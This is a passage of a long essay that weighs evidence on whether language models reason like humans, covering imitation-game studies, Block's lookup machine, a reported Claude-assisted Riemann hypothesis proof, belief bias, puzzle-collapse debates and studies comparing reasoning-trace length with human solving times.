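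Whether someone is answerable for a judgment doesn't bear directly on whether the judgment was good. A clever child can judge correctly without being answerable for the result, and a negligent doctor is answerable even for a decision that involved hardly any judgment. So Quattrociocchi and colleagues could be wrong about belief and still be right to want a named person to answer for important decisions. Hospitals already do this when a junior doctor makes a diagnosis and a senior colleague takes responsibility for it.

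## What do a machine's successes and mistakes show about how it reasons?

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth answering. In 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Freire and colleagues point out that he did not say a machine that wins must be thinking. The game compares only what people and machines can do, not how they do it.

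An early program did well at a version of this game by simple means. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues tested PARRY, which imitated a man with paranoid beliefs. It looked for key words in what an interviewer typed, adjusted numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust, and chose a reply to match. About 40 psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and identified the program correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. But a paranoid patient may dodge a question or suddenly bring up the Mafia, so the program's failures to follow the conversation looked like symptoms.

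In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's original version of the imitation game, in which interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who used internet slang, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego notes. Without the personality instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than the far more capable GPT-4o. The game evidently measures manner as much as ability, and interrogators who mostly make small talk learn little about how anyone reasons.

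### The machine that looks everything up

A harder interrogation would not entirely remove the difficulty. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that could pass any typed test of fixed length without working anything out, and that he thought had no intelligence. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time the interrogator types a line, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. If she types in the marble problem, she gets the right answer because a programmer once wrote it down.

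The example shows that we can't define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. No real system works this way, though, because the table would be impossibly large. With only a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the table would have to cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A comment below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, signed by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, calls the size of Block's table "beside the point". Maudlin argues that once we know an unintelligent system could give the right answers, it is an open question how small such a system could be, and that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe. But this last step assumes that language models are unintelligent. We are sure that Block's table is unintelligent because we know how it works, and nothing in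 it depends on what follows from what. A system that fits into a data centre has to use the same machinery for a vast number of conversations, and we can't tell from its size what that machinery does.

A machine that answers correctly might still rely on shortcuts. In 1904, a horse called Clever Hans amazed people in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for a slight change in the questioner's expression when his taps reached the right number. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells this story in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), along with a modern counterpart. An AI system was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers, and it could still answer them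 when researchers removed the diagrams. Something in the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

### A proof that nobody had

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than √*x*. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

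On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar but easier statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the logic.

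Claude can't have retrieved its proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from its training text, because no proof existed. It also can't have picked up cues from people who knew the answer, as the horse Clever Hans did, because nobody knew it. A proof checker couldn't have supplied the right steps, since it can only reject bad ones. Nor did anyone choose the problem afterwards because it suited AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that this was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

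A few months before the proof, Mitchell had raised another possibility in Quanta Magazine. Decades ago, Douglas Lenat wrote a program that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Mitchell wondered how many wrong paths a current model takes and how it finds the right one. Blind trial and error can't have found a proof this long, so something must have steered the search very well. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic soon rewrote the proof, with Claude's help, in about 76,000 lines. If each line had offered only two choices, there would have been 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, a number with almost 23,000 digits.

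Alpöge guided some of the work. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov about a simpler relative of the problem. That argument depends on a kind of repeated counting that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. As an example of Claude's contribution, Alpöge says that it proposed how long a chain of other operations should be to replace the counting. The proof is therefore evidence about a person and a model working together, so we can't credit all of it to the model. Human guidance explains less in other cases. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

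Sceptics can also say that the model recombined existing mathematics. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said this of earlier AI proofs in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, and added that some of those problems were open only because they were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is famous, so the point about obscurity doesn't apply to it. The proof does draw on a great deal of published number theory. But almost every proof in the subject does too, and if recombining existing results shows that a machine isn't reasoning, it shows the same of most mathematicians. The difficulty lies in knowing which results to combine and how.

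The proof is much weaker evidence of whether Claude found it the way a human would. A Lean file records which statements follow from which, but not the order in which anyone thought of them or what they tried first. The long and short versions prove the same theorems, although one is more than 200 times as long as the other. Even the finished argument is hard for people to follow, and Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide still relies on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove. Published human proofs also leave out most of how their authors found them, so any proof is limited in what it can show about a reasoner.

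### From results to general intelligence

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They require breadth across subjects and competence in each, but not perfection, since no person is perfect. According to Johnson, they describe three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving, and the highest is a revolutionary breakthrough of a kind few people ever make. They thought the best models had reached the first two. The Riemann proof is a strong candidate for the third, at least in mathematics.

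Like some of Searle's critics, Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's minds by behaviour and should judge machines in the same way. Maudlin objects that we already know other people have brains like our own. He compares the inference to judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you learn that many people have been making convincing imitations. His objection is right about fluent conversation, which developers train models to imitate. It is less persuasive about a proof, because something that merely looked like a proof would not get past the checkers.

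When another reader asked whether any performance could be good enough by itself, Maudlin said no. He thinks that to call something intelligent is to say that it does something suitably similar to what we do. Chen and colleagues explicitly deny that intelligence has to follow the human model. They disagree with Maudlin about what the word means, so no result in mathematics will settle the question. Someone could therefore accept Chen and colleagues' whole argument and still think that machines reason nothing like people.

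Other critics object to the word "general". *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that human-level intelligence is a mixture of abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues start from the usual definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Yet when critics bring up tasks that involve a body, Chen and colleagues reply that this reflects "an anthropocentric bias". Story has a point, because defining general intelligence by human tasks is already anthropocentric.

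Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence should include reliable performance in new situations and lasting goals. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. The experiment is a reason not to infer general intelligence from one skill, but Chen and colleagues relied on many. Mitchell's example from radiology is closer to their case. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody should train as a radiologist any more because AI would take over. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, even though AI can beat doctors on tests of reading scans. Mitchell argues that this is because a job is more than a series of well-defined tasks, though rising demand for scans could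 also explain part of the shortage.

### Decoys

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue, more radically, that training a machine on human behaviour cannot in practice create human-like cognition. They therefore call the systems that seem to have it "decoys".

Van Rooij and colleagues support this with a theorem. In their scenario, an engineer has perfect data, meaning as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She wants a method for finding a program that matches people's behavior at least slightly better than chance. They prove that if a method could always find such a program in a reasonable time, it could also solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

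The weak point is the word "always". Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied that the proof concerns arbitrary patterns of data, whereas human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. Theorists showed long ago that training even a three-neuron network is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers train networks with billions of weights. So we can't conclude from the theorem that any given system has failed to learn something.

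Van Rooij and colleagues also warn, independently of the theorem, that treating these systems as models of human thinking will give us a distorted picture of it. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (Guest, 2026) counts as AI any artefact that seems to do human cognitive labour, including an abacus or an alarm clock. The alarm clock replaced the knocker-upper, who woke people by tapping on their windows. It does the job well, but nobody would study it to find out how the knocker-upper knew the time. Claude's proof might similarly teach us very little about mathematicians. Still, "decoy" is a misleading name for a system that gets results, because it suggests something that only looks right, and a correct proof is valid whoever or whatever produced it.

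### Mistakes that people make too

"All trout can swim. All fish can swim. Therefore all trout are fish." Many people accept arguments like this, although the conclusion doesn't follow. Replace "fish" with "ducks" and hardly anyone accepts the argument. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

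In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested several language models for the same bias. They kept the logical form of the problems fixed and varied whether the content agreed with common beliefs, contradicted them or used made-up words. They also used a puzzle that involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. People find it hard when the rule is about letters and numbers, and easier when it is about something familiar. Both the models and people did better when the content supported the logically correct answer.

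The models learned from text written by people who have this bias, so they may have picked up the mistake without the process behind it. This makes the bias weaker evidence of a shared process than a human mistake that nobody built into the models would normally be. The models may also have acquired it in their own way. Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues found in 2025 that models' internal patterns for marking an argument as valid overlap with those for marking a statement as plausible. Strengthening the plausibility pattern made the models more likely to call an argument valid. This overlap explains the bias in models well, but people may have it for a different reason.

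In Evans's experiment, believability changed people's answers by 61 percentage points for invalid arguments and by 33 for valid ones. A model that reproduced this difference would be better evidence of a shared process than one that reproduced only the bias. Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models on syllogisms and found that the larger models were more logical than both the smaller ones and people, though they still committed some of the same fallacies. If newer models lose the bias altogether, the bias will have been a poor guide to how they reason.

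### Mistakes that come from predicting text

Some errors look less human. *Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 study by Tom McCoy and colleagues, includes the experiment in which GPT-4 counted 30 letters far better than 29. In another test, GPT-4 had to decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was likely English, but only 13% when it was unlikely. The procedure is the same in both cases, so anyone who simply followed it would do equally well on both. In her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell compares such traces of training to biases that people retain from early evolution.

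McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. It did much better overall, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely. Training for correct answers had weakened the effect of text prediction without removing it. A model that can write and run code can now avoid this problem, because a decoding program works the same way on every sentence.

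These results are good evidence that the models weren't reliably following the procedure. They don't show that the models differ from people, who also read a smudged word more easily when they can guess it from the sentence. To show a difference, researchers would have to give people the same ciphers and find that the likelihood of the answer affected their performance less than it affected the models'.

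### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts this collapse with the gold medals such models soon won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Apple researchers used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew. They did no better when they were given the solution procedure.

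Alex Lawsen replied within days that some of the failures came from the test. Another puzzle involved ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers counted the models as wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also pointed out that the models could not write enough text to list every move for the largest towers. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well.

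He was clearly right about the impossible puzzles, but the limit on output length explains only part of the other failures. Solving the puzzle with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, and the models could write about 64,000. But they were already failing at around ten discs, where the full list of moves would have fitted easily.

Occasional slips could explain those failures. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect solution is

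*p* to the power (2ᴺ − 1).

With *p* = 0.999, the chance of a solution without mistakes is 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. Accuracy would collapse even though the solver had the right method throughout, and telling it the method would make no difference. The Apple study didn't test people, but hardly anyone could write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that they were unable to think.

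Slips don't explain all of the mistakes. Claude 3.7 could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river puzzle that takes only 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. The difference in performance between the two puzzles is better evidence of a real weakness than the collapse itself.

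Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a system of language models to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call to a model proposed just one move, and the system chose each move by a vote among several calls. Voting can correct slips, so the result supports the view that slips caused the collapse. It is not evidence that models can plan the solution themselves, because the researchers had supplied the strategy.

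### Competence and performance

Psychologists would say the dispute about the discs concerns the difference between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does under particular test conditions. The distinction is familiar from research on babies. Infants under about nine months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists thought that infants this young do know this, but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to get it.

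Tests can also overstate competence. Mitchell and colleagues gave people and three models puzzles in which a rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another, and asked them to state the rule as well as apply it. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the other cases, the models relied on a wrong rule that happened to work or on a feature that the puzzle's designer hadn't intended. When given pictures instead of text, the models sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they had misjudged the grid's size.

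The 70% figure needs careful interpretation because people saw colours, while the models in the text version were given digits that stood for colours. Some of the models' unintended rules were about the digits, and a person who had only the digits might also have looked for patterns in them.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed that researchers avoid this sort of unfairness by putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a task suited to it that tests the same ability. For example, image-recognition networks that must choose from a fixed list of labels sometimes label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, which seems very unlike human vision. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people such pictures and a similar choice, people tended to pick the same labels as the networks.

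Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf apply the same idea to language models and describe two errors that sceptics make. One is to overlook that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found, for instance, that small models did badly when asked whether a sentence was grammatical, although they gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones. The other error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model has an ability just because it uses a different method from ours.

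A difference in method between a model and people doesn't show that the model can't reason, but it does matter to whether the model reasons as people do. Defenders who blame a model's failure on the test need to name the obstacle and show that the failure disappears without it.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT models to complete letter analogies such as "abc becomes abd, so what does pqrs become?" using an alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as they did with the normal alphabet, but the models did substantially worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had reported the models' original success, replied that the scrambled version requires precise counting of positions, which GPT-4 was bad at. When they let it write and run code to do the counting, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people. This is good evidence that counting was the obstacle,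 at least for GPT-4, though without code the model depended on the familiar alphabet more than people do.

Critics can also protect their view by changing the standard after each success. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a small study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophers for three years. As the philosophers got to know generative AI better, they increasingly recognised its formal competence, but they also narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. In interviews they emphasised understanding, embodiment and responsibility. But when they rated responses without knowing their source, they credited AI with the kinds of originality they associated with human philosophers.

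Meng and colleagues suggest that AI may have prompted the philosophers to think harder about what matters in their subject, which would be a good reason to change a standard. People had little reason to ask whether philosophy requires a body when everyone who did it had one. But a reader who doesn't know who wrote a response can't detect embodiment in the writing, so if embodiment is essential, the philosophers would need some other reason to think that a response from an author without a body was worse philosophy.

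## Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Most people take longer to add 47 and 38 than to add 4 and 3, even if they get both sums right. A test score doesn't show this difference, but it can show up in relative complexity evidence, which compares how much time or effort different problems take. Reasoning models make this evidence easier to collect for machines, because the length of their reasoning traces varies from one problem to the next.

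De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of these traces, in tokens, with the time people took. They used seven kinds of problem: sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, judgements about whether statements are consistent, questions about how things are ordered, everyday questions of cause and effect, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

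Within each kind of problem, the correlation between how long people took and the length of the traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, averaged 0.57. Squaring this gives 0.32, so trace length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times. When de Varda and colleagues compared only the averages for the seven kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97. People took the least time on sums and the most on ARC puzzles, and the model's traces were also shortest for sums and longest for ARC puzzles. Five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

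### Seven averages

The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it is between averages. Suppose a school calculates the average shoe size and vocabulary of each of seven year groups. The correlation will be close to 1, because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but within a single class shoe size barely predicts vocabulary. Averaging removes the differences between individuals and leaves whatever separates the groups. The seven kinds of problem differ in many ways. An ARC puzzle, for instance, gives the solver much more to take in and write down than a sum does, so almost any system would spend longer on it.

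Seven points also fix a correlation only loosely. The usual method converts *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 2.09 and the standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.80 to 0.996. Even that treats the seven kinds as a random sample of reasoning problems, although de Varda and colleagues chose them. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could have many causes. The lower figure of 0.57 is better evidence, because it comes from problems of the same kind.

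### Three letters and three replies

In early 2026, PNAS, which had published the study, printed three critical letters, each with a reply. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the exchange.

Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't show a similar mechanism, and compared people and models to a bird and a car. The analogy is presumably that both take longer over a longer journey, but studying a car's engine wouldn't teach us about wings. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match was still worth explaining, and that they were claiming a similarity at the "rational" level, not the algorithmic one. In Marr's terms, that is roughly a claim about the problem being solved and what it demands of a solver with limited resources. The reply is reasonable, but with it they give up any claim to have shown strong equivalence. *The cost of thinking*, MIT News'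 account of the original study, made a stronger claim, that reasoning models have, in at least one important way, "a human-like approach to thinking".

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at several levels of reasoning effort and with its reasoning trace removed. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with two-digit numbers as for sums with single digits, though people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may simply be reproducing a pattern in their training examples, where harder problems come with longer solutions.

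Their test of accuracy is weak because the problems were easy for current models. DeepSeek-R1 averages 97% on these six tasks, against 86% for people, which leaves little room for extra effort to improve its accuracy. Arthur later ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b on more ambiguous problems. High effort raised its accuracy from 54% to 69% on the third that people found hardest, but made no significant difference on the easiest third. So extra writing can help on harder problems. Vankov and colleagues' argument is stronger for easy problems, because if a model answers just as well without a trace, the length of its usual trace can't measure work that it needed to do.

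Yueqing Hu worried in a letter that a trace may not record the computation that produces the answer. It could be "performative scaffolding", text that influences what the model writes next without describing the network's computation. *Beyond Semantics* gives this some support. It reports that models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct ones. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace needn't be faithful for its length to reflect how demanding a problem is. They have a point. An examiner could learn which questions a candidate found hard by counting the sheets of scrap paper used for each, even if the handwriting were illegible. But this works only if the candidate used the paper to work out the answers and didn't fill it out of habit, so Vankov's question remains.

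### Turning the effort up and down

In a follow-up experiment, Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on the same six tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles because they seem to depend more on vision than language. The correlation with people's times was significant for every task at every setting, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. On average, it barely changed with effort.

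Hu and Wang present this as evidence that the match is a stable product of training. But the setting also hardly changed the length of the traces. For sums, the average length was about the same at high and low effort. Hu and Wang say that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't alter the traces, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. They infer that the setting limits how much the model may write, while training determines how much it does write for each problem. That is plausible, but it means nobody has yet tested whether the match holds when a model thinks for much longer or much less time than usual. The setting's small effect on trace length also weakens the part of Vankov's experiment that relied on the same setting, though not the part that removed the trace.

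Their analysis of arithmetic is more informative. They compared four pairs of easier and harder sums: addition and subtraction, sums without and with carrying, sums of two and three numbers, and sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. Two models and two formats, digits and words, gave 16 predictions at each effort setting. The models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 cases. Because the setting made so little difference, this is closer to testing 16 predictions three times than to testing 48 separate ones. A prediction also counted as correct however small the difference was. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the models writing the same amount for every sum. The exception was the smaller model on one-digit and two-digit sums written in words, which is close to the comparison where Vankov and colleagues had seen little difference.

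Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, but the smaller one did not. A template for writing more on harder-looking problems wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. But an effect that is significant in only one format may be nearly the same size in both, so Hu and Wang would need to test the difference directly before anyone could rely much on this result.

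### Copying the traces of another model

Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, which means training them to reproduce a larger model's reasoning traces. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether distilled models still match human times as the larger models do. The first half of the title is a Chinese saying about a person who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally.

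They tested six models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, along with the ordinary chat versions of the same models, which they prompted to think step by step.

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97% |
| Six models trained to copy R1's traces | 0.34 | 90% |
| Ordinary versions of the same six models | 0.53 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning training | 0.56 | 96% |

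The copies solved more problems than the ordinary versions but matched people less well. Hu and colleagues think this is because the two kinds of training assign credit differently. When developers reward correct answers, training reinforces long traces only if they tend to lead to correct answers. A model that learns by copying gets as much credit for reproducing filler as for reproducing a decisive step, so it may learn to write at length without learning when length is useful.

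They also found that the copies used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary versions. This fixed multiplier can't explain the fall, though they treat it as the mechanism. They took logarithms of the trace lengths before calculating the correlations, so multiplying every length by 2.44 adds 0.89 to every logarithm and leaves the correlations unchanged. The copies must also have distributed their tokens differently across problems. Hu and colleagues' data support this, since the copies' trace lengths across problems correlated with R1's at only 0.32.

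The study is evidence against Vankov and colleagues' explanation. If models matched people only because they had learned from examples with longer solutions for harder problems, training on R1's traces should have produced a close match. But Hu and colleagues overstate their case when they say that human-like effort emerges from training with rewards, because DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary chat models showed most of the match without R1's kind of training. The fall from 0.64 to 0.34 is also barely significant (*p* = 0.044), and the higher figure comes from a single model.

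### Choosing the best explanation

A model might learn to write more in response to syllogism forms that are usually difficult, without doing any more searching. To make this less likely, Arthur used problems whose form doesn't reveal their difficulty. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The official answer is the phone. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

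Arthur gave 160 such problems to 120 people, 40 to each person. People took longer on longer texts (correlation 0.67), so Arthur used partial correlations to remove the effect of text length from both the human times and the trace lengths. These correlations ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20, but this wasn't significantly lower than R1's 0.33. Model size didn't predict how closely a model matched people.

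When Arthur sampled gpt-oss-20b's output with some randomness and averaged 25 attempts at each problem, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. A single trace varies partly by chance, as a single person's time does, so studies that use one trace per problem probably understate the match between people and models.

People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning and hadn't memorised the answers. But there were only two options, so 47.8% means that people split about evenly. Some of these problems, perhaps including the one about Alec jumping up in front of the audience, may have no clear answer. In that case people and models would disagree with the official answer for the same reason, and their shared errors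 would be evidence of unclear problems more than of how anyone solved them. Problems on which most people confidently choose the same wrong answer would be better evidence.

Arthur's data also allow a rough comparison of machine–person agreement with person–person agreement. The times of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half with a reliability of 0.86, which limits how much of the variation in human times any model could explain. The best single-attempt model explained about 35% of that explainable variation. That is a lot for two such different systems, but people resembled each other much more closely than any of these models resembled them.

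### Giving up and carrying on

Two students may agree about which exam questions are hard and still treat them differently. One tries a hard question for a minute and moves on, while the other fills four pages and gets the answer wrong. Both spend more time on hard questions than on easy ones, so a correlation across questions can't distinguish the two students.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, looked for this sort of difference in the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. (This is Han-yu Wang, not Hu's co-author.) It isn't enough to compare the length of right and wrong answers. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, for example, reports that OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds over surgery questions it got right and 2.5 over those it got wrong, but harder questions would produce that pattern in almost anyone. Wang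 therefore compared successes and failures on the same problem, using the formula

log *t* = *α* + *βc* + *γ*(*c* × *m*) + (solver) + (problem).

Here *t* is the time or the number of tokens, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *m* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The last two terms adjust for slow or wordy solvers and for hard problems. If success is related to length in the same way for people and models, *γ* is zero.

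On the ARC puzzles, *γ* was −0.66, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.50. The ratio of the length of successful attempts to that of failed attempts was therefore about half as large for models as for people (e^−0.66 ≈ 0.52). In separate analyses, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Yet the reasoning models with enough data tended to write more on the puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

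The difference seems to come partly from people who stop early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. When Wang controlled for the number of changes, the link between time and success shrank by about half, so much of the extra time went into working on the puzzle. Words such as "wait" and "actually" were more common in the models' failed traces than in successful traces of similar length.

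The everyday questions of cause and effect gave a similar but smaller result (*γ* = −0.41). The results for the questions about order were less clear. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both, and only a joint analysis showed a difference. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on these questions, so we can't conclude much from them.

The ARC result is also limited in what it shows about any one reasoner. The data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so Wang had to compare one model's success with another model's failure. The human data don't identify who made each attempt. Perhaps conscientious volunteers worked longer and succeeded more often, without anyone judging when to stop. The models also did poorly on these puzzles, with QwQ-32B failing 380 out of 400. Newer models that solve most of them may behave differently.

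Other evidence suggests that people do adjust their thinking to what it is likely to achieve. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, examined more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more useful. Stronger players did this more. Wang describes the underlying rule as continuing to think only while

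E[*V*(next state) − *V*(present state)] > *κ*,

where *V* is the value of stopping with the best answer found so far and *κ* is the cost of a little more thought. A volunteer who would like to finish and have lunch has a high *κ*. A model's *κ* depends on its training, and the reward that Xie and colleagues used for knights-and-knaves puzzles included no charge for length at all. A model trained that way has nothing to lose by carrying on, so its long failures could be part of a sensible policy. To find out, Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same problems. If accuracy stops rising while the traces keep growing, the extra writing is wasted.

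### Would any competent solver show the same ordering?

Adding three numbers takes more additions than adding two, whether a person, an abacus or a computer program does it. So we learn very little about people or models from seeing both do more work on the longer sum. The problems themselves might likewise explain most of the difficulty ordering that de Varda and colleagues found.

Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, extends the match to content moderation, which depends more on judgement than calculation. The effort of three leading models predicted how long people took to decide, and both people and models put in more effort when the important variables were held constant. But almost any decision-maker would find a choice harder when the considerations that usually settle it are the same on both sides.

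The follow-up studies compared people only with language models. None included a program known to work differently from people, such as a conventional theorem prover. A prover's steps on the syllogisms might match human times as well as R1's traces do.

DeepSeek-V3's results hint that the ordering appears in any system that can solve the problems. Its match with people was 0.56 on the six easier tasks, where it was nearly always right, but about zero on the ARC puzzles, of which it solved fewer than 5%. The models that copied R1's traces are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, because they solved problems better than the ordinary models but matched people less. However, the same problems may have been hard for them too, and padding in their traces may have hidden it.

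If people and models shared an inefficiency, like the needless searching in Sternberg's memory experiments, it would be much harder to explain by the problems alone. The closest result from reasoning models is that carrying has an effect when numbers are written in digits but not when they are written in words, and the evidence for this is thin.

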